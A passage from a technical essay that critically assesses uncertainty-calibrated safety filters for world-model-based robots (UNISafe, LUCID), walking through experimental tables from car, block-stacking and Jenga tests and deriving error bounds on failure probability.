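The guarantee limits false alarms on familiar recordings but does not limit missed failures. If the uncertainty signal were a random number that ignored the images and actions, the calibrated threshold would still meet the guarantee by passing about 90 per cent of familiar recordings, but it would also pass about 90 per cent of dangerous ones.

Most alarms can be false even if familiar transitions rarely exceed the threshold, because unfamiliar transitions may be rarer still. Suppose 100 transitions in 10,000 are unfamiliar, and the signal detects half of them but also flags a tenth of the familiar ones. It then raises 50 correct alarms and 990 false ones. Seo and colleagues are therefore wrong to infer that a transition above the threshold "can be reliably classified as OOD" from the rarity of such values on familiar data.

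Calibration can't correct an encoding error either. If the encoder maps a misplaced object and an ordinary one to the same latent state, as in the earlier colour example, any threshold low enough to flag the first would also flag the second.

Exchangeability is also a problem once the filter is running, because the fallback policy then chooses some of the actions, whereas the calibration recordings come from the same collection as the training data. The fallback policy has learned to choose actions with a high safety value, and a transition whose disagreement is mistakenly low can have a high safety value. Even if such transitions are rare in the recordings, the policy may often choose actions that lead to them.

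### Six calibrated signals on one simulated car

One test with the simulated car shows how little the guarantee determines. The car had to stay out of two strips along the edges of its arena, and none of its 1,000 training drives had entered them. Seo and colleagues calibrated six signals on the same held-out drives and built a safety filter from each. The last column gives the share of drives from random starts in which the filter kept the car safe.

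| Signal | Unsafe states judged safe | Safe states judged safe | Safe drives |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Jensen–Rényi divergence | 4.9% | 93.1% | 96.7% |
| Variance of the means | 2.8% | 88.8% | 93.8% |
| Ensemble inside the RSSM | 2.4% | 84.6% | 92.5% |
| Largest predicted variance | 11.9% | 78.5% | 79.0% |
| Density of latent state and action | 12.3% | 98.1% | 76.9% |
| Density of latent state alone | 43.8% | 99.3% | 64.0% |

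All six thresholds came from the same calibration method, but the share of unsafe states that the filter misjudged ranged from 2.4 to 43.8 per cent. The density of state and action had almost the same balanced accuracy as the variance of the means, but it missed over four times as many unsafe states and kept far fewer drives safe.

The calibrated threshold suited the divergence. When the researchers raised it by 0.3, the filter classified 56 per cent of the unsafe states as safe. When they lowered it by 0.3, the share of safe states it classified as safe fell from 93 to 85 per cent. This is a good result for the method on this task, but it depended on the scores that the unfamiliar states happened to receive, which the calibration did not measure.

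In another test, the car had to avoid a circular obstacle. The training data contained 1,000 expert drives that avoided it and 50 random drives, some of which hit it. A filter based only on the recorded failures classified 30 per cent of unsafe states as safe, and adding the disagreement term reduced this to 5 per cent. From 181 difficult starts, with the car facing the obstacle, the term raised the share of safe drives from 63 to 82 per cent. The benefit was confined to these hard cases. Over about 10,000 starts of all kinds, 98 per cent of drives were safe without the term and 97 per cent with it.

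To get these results, Seo and colleagues also tracked the car's true position, which a camera-only robot would not have. They used it to waive the disagreement penalty outside the arena. Leaving the arena was safe but unfamiliar, and a penalty there would have discouraged the car from steering around the obstacle.

The benefit also shrank as the recordings covered more failures. With no random drives, UNISafe had a balanced accuracy of 0.84, while the filter that used only recorded failures had 0.50, no better than chance. With 500 or more random drives, both reached 0.97.

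### Pulling blocks from a stack

In a harder simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three so that the top block came to rest on the bottom one. Each filter trained on 3,000 recordings, except the one that learned only from successes, which trained on 1,500. A DreamerV3 agent proposed the actions, and each filter ran from 1,000 random starts.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished |
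|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Trained on successes only | 71% | 28% | 1% |
| Known failures and density | 66% | 24% | 10% |
| Known failures and variance of the means | 54% | 18% | 28% |
| Known failures and Jensen–Rényi divergence | 72% | 20% | 8% |

The variance of the means had the lowest failure rate, although its two-point advantage over the divergence is within sampling error. It also triggered interventions on about half of all steps. The success rate matters as much as the failure rate, because an arm that never moved would have no failures. The divergence had a much higher success rate than the variance of the means.

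UNISafe failed in 20 per cent of its 1,000 test runs, although its calibration level was 5 per cent. The 5 per cent applies to alarms on familiar recordings, not to failures. The test runs are better evidence about safety than the calibration, because they estimate the failure rate itself, to within about 2.5 points, for starts and proposed actions like those in the test.

The researchers repeated the experiment with a diffusion policy, which generates actions by refining random noise and was trained on 200 safe recordings. It failed in 44 per cent of attempts on its own, 51 per cent with the filter based only on recorded failures, and 15 per cent with UNISafe. The increase from 44 to 51 per cent suggests that a fallback policy can do harm when it relies on wrong predictions. Unfinished attempts again rose with UNISafe, from 4 to 28 per cent. When the blocks also varied in size, weight and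 friction, UNISafe reduced failures from 52 to 22 per cent for the DreamerV3 agent and from 58 to 31 per cent for the diffusion policy.

In the Jenga test, Seo and colleagues replayed 50 action sequences that had brought the tower down. The tower fell in 82 per cent of the replays with the filter that covers only known failures, and in 8 per cent with UNISafe. UNISafe intervened on 19 per cent of steps, compared with 8 per cent for the known-failure filter, even though that filter had a stricter safety margin (0.2 instead of 0.05) to compensate for its overly optimistic values. This is strong evidence that UNISafe stops dangerous actions on that tower. But because every original sequence ended in collapse, the test doesn't measure how often UNISafe would hinder a competent operator. The block arrangement was also the same in every attempt, apart from small shifts.

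### Familiar randomness and worst-case outcomes

Disagreement should stay low when an outcome is random but familiar, and UNISafe then averages over the possible outcomes. Seo and Bajcsy (2026) address this limitation in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, using the example of a robot that slides a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate. The same movement may serve the egg properly or flip it over, depending on how slippery the spatula is, which the camera can't show.

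Their method, LUCID (unrelated to LucidWM), plans against an imaginary opponent that makes the outcome as bad as it plausibly could be. At each step the opponent replaces the predicted distribution $f$ over next latent states with a worse one, $f^d$, from a restricted set $\mathcal F$. The safety value becomes

$$
V(z)=\min\Big\{\ell(z),\;\max_a\min_{f^d\in\mathcal F}\mathbb E_{z'\sim f^d}\big[V(z')\big]\Big\}.
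$$

The set contains every $f^d$ for which the KL divergence from $f^d$ to $f$ is below a limit and which gives only a small probability to latent states that a density model classifies as unfamiliar. For a Gaussian of fixed width, moving the mean by $m$ standard deviations produces a KL divergence of $m^2/2$ nats, so a limit of 2 nats would let the opponent move the mean by up to two standard deviations.

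Conformal prediction sets both limits. The KL limit is based on the largest single-step divergence between the encoder's posterior and the model's prior in each calibration recording. With an error level of 1 per cent, as in the car tests, at least 99 per cent of new recordings should stay within the limit at every step. UNISafe's guarantee is different because it allows some transitions in each recording to exceed its threshold.

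Seo and Bajcsy tested how the limits affect the filter, using a simulated car that drifted randomly sideways and lengthways. Doubling the calibrated KL limit raised the share of safe states the filter rejected from 2 to 73 per cent. Halving it raised the share of unsafe states the filter accepted from 7 to 27 per cent. Without the density condition, the filter rejected 76 per cent of the safe states, because the opponent could produce impossible accidents.

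In the next simulation, an arm tilts one block so that a second slides off it onto a third. The table compares LUCID with a filter that averages over outcomes. Each cell lists failures, then successes. Mass, friction and bounciness varied between attempts in every row except the last.

| Source of the actions | No filter | Average outcome | LUCID |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DreamerV3 agent | 54%; 44% | 54%; 45% | 19%; 73% |
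| Diffusion policy | 42%; 55% | 40%; 56% | 24%; 63% |
| Replayed human actions | 47%; 33% | 40%; 31% | 11%; 34% |
| DreamerV3 agent, fixed physics | 56%; 43% | 39%; 60% | 18%; 81% |

With the replayed human actions, LUCID prevented most failures but hardly changed the success rate, so most of the attempts it kept from failing ended without completing the task. The gain with fixed physics suggests that planning for bad outcomes also helps when the uncertainty comes from the camera's limited view or errors in the model.

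On the real arm, LUCID reduced the failure rate of the egg task from 44 to 13 per cent in replays on three spatula surfaces. In a separate test, the robot sampled eight action sequences from its policy and chose the one with the best predicted outcome. Using LUCID's pessimistic predictions raised the success rate from 35 to 70 per cent, though each method had only 20 attempts.

The calibrated KL limit depends on the encoder, because it bounds the distance between the encoder's output and the model's forecast. If both put an object in the same wrong place, the guarantee holds but the robot reaches for the wrong spot. The opponent also can't simulate an accident that the world model has never learned to represent. Seo and Bajcsy add that their software enforces the two limits only through penalties, and that the search for bad outcomes takes the model away from the data used to calibrate it.

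### Bounds on the error of a latent model

Seo and colleagues describe UNISafe's guarantee as component-level and leave system-level assurances to future work. A system-level guarantee would have to connect the latent model's predictions to what happens to the robot. Reinforcement learning theory offers a starting point.

Gelada, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *DeepMDP*, compare an environment with a latent model of it. Let $\phi(s)$ be the encoder's output for the real state $s$, and let bars mark the latent model's versions of the reward $R$ and the transition probabilities $P$. They define two errors:

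$$
\begin{aligned}
L_R&=\big|R(s,a)-\bar R(\phi(s),a)\big|\\
L_P&=W\big(\phi P(\cdot\mid s,a),\;\bar P(\cdot\mid\phi(s),a)\big).
\end{aligned}
$$

The reward error measures how far the predicted reward is from the real one. The transition error measures how far the model's prediction is from the encoded result of a step in the real environment. $W$ is the Wasserstein distance, the least average movement needed to turn one distribution into the other.

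Suppose these errors never exceed $L_R$ and $L_P$ anywhere, and that moving the latent state by a distance $d$ changes the model's value by at most $K_Vd$. Let $\Delta$ be the largest gap between a policy's real value and its value in the model. One step adds at most $L_R$ through the reward and $\gamma K_VL_P$ through the next state, and the remaining gap is at most $\gamma\Delta$. Therefore $\Delta\le L_R+\gamma K_VL_P+\gamma\Delta$, which gives

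$$
\Delta\le\frac{L_R+\gamma K_VL_P}{1-\gamma}.
$$

The same reasoning limits how much the values of two real states can differ when the encoder maps them to the same latent state. If both errors are zero everywhere, the two values must be equal under any policy the theorem covers. If a leaning tower and an upright one shared a latent state but had different outcomes, at least one of the two errors would be positive somewhere.

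A small transition error alone does not show that the latent states retain useful information. An encoder that gives every image the same latent state has a transition error of zero, because the next state is perfectly predictable. Only the reward error can reveal that the encoder has discarded everything. Such collapse is a practical risk. *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2021) reports that, on a task of balancing a pole on a cart, an encoder trained on uniformly sampled data used only two latent states.

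### The price of a bound on failure

Delgrange and colleagues extend the theory to the probability of reaching a failure. Their latent states are discrete, and their bound on the average error in this probability, with later failures counting for less, is

$$
\frac{\gamma L_P}{1-\gamma}.
$$

$L_P$ is an average over the states the policy visits in the real environment. To estimate it, the robot runs the policy and averages $1-\bar P$ over the steps, where $\bar P$ is the probability the model assigned to the latent state that followed. Their result requires $\ln(4/\delta)/(2e^2)$ steps for the estimate to be within $e$ of the true average with confidence $1-\delta$.

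With $\gamma=0.99$, the bound multiplies any transition error by 99. The robot would need about 8.6 million steps to keep sampling error from adding more than 0.05 to the bound on the failure probability, at 95 per cent confidence. Collecting them would take 159 hours at 15 steps per second, the rate of the Jenga cameras. This estimate uses Hoeffding's inequality, which in its usual form assumes independent samples, so correlated steps from a real robot might require more.

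Randomness makes the estimate worse because the robot can measure only an upper limit on $L_P$, and that limit rises when outcomes are random. Suppose the model is perfect and one step in a hundred has two equally likely outcomes. The model gives each outcome a probability of one half, so the measured average is 0.005. The resulting bound on the failure probability is 0.495, although the true error is zero.

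An average bound also gives little information about rare states, which are likely to include a tower about to fall. When the encoder merges two states, Delgrange and colleagues multiply the bound by the sum of the reciprocals of the states' frequencies. If the average bound is 0.05 and the robot spends 10 per cent of its time in one state and 1 per cent in the other, the factor is 110 and the bound becomes 5.5, which is useless for a probability because probabilities can't exceed 1.

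### Which error to measure, and on which data

The failure bound has no term for errors in recognizing failures because Delgrange and colleagues assume that the encoder preserves the labels, meaning that two states with the same latent state must both be failures or both be safe. They satisfy this assumption by writing the known label directly into the latent state. The Jenga robot can't do this because it has to infer from the images whether the tower has fallen.

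A guarantee for such a robot therefore has to include the error in the encoded margin. Write $\ell^\star(s)$ for the true margin, from a simulator, a human label or a separate sensor, and let

$$
e_\ell=\max_s\big|\ell^\star(s)-\ell(\phi(s))\big| .
$$

Neither paper covers a value defined by the worst future moment, but a similar argument works for a fixed fallback policy over $T$ steps. Taking a minimum never enlarges an error, so the margin error enters once, while the transition error can add up:

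$$
\big|V^\star(s)-V(\phi(s))\big|\le e_\ell+T\,K_V\,e_P .
$$

$V^\star$ is the true worst margin under the fallback policy, or its expected value if outcomes are random. $e_P$ is the largest transition error that the policy encounters, and $K_V$ again limits how fast the model's value can change. With $e_\ell=0.05$, $e_P=0.005$, $K_V=1$ and 30 steps, the value could be wrong by 0.2, so a filter that accepts any state with a value above 0.1 could accept an unsafe state.

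Both errors have to be measured in runs where the fallback policy controls the real robot, with the lighting, objects and camera positions that the robot will face in use. The training recordings can't replace these runs. If the recordings contain only one block colour, $e_\ell$ may be tiny on all of them and large for the first block of another colour. Sampling also can't establish a maximum error, because the sample may not include the worst case.

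One could avoid the maximum by applying conformal prediction to the outcome itself. Each calibration run would let the complete filter control the robot and would produce the score

$$
S=V(\phi(s_0))-\min_t\ell^\star(s_t),
$$

which is the amount by which the initial safety value overestimated the worst true margin. With 30 such runs and a 10 per cent level, the 28th smallest score gives a correction $q$. If future runs are exchangeable with these, the probability that a run starts with a value above $q$ and still ends in failure is at most 10 per cent. This statement does cover missed failures, including those that a wrong encoding causes, because the true margin doesn't pass through the encoder.

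The drawback is that the calibration runs must be allowed to fail. A 1 per cent level would need at least 99 runs, and retraining the encoder or the fallback policy would require a new set because the system would have changed. The probability is again an average over runs, so it could be much higher for an unusual tower than for an ordinary one.
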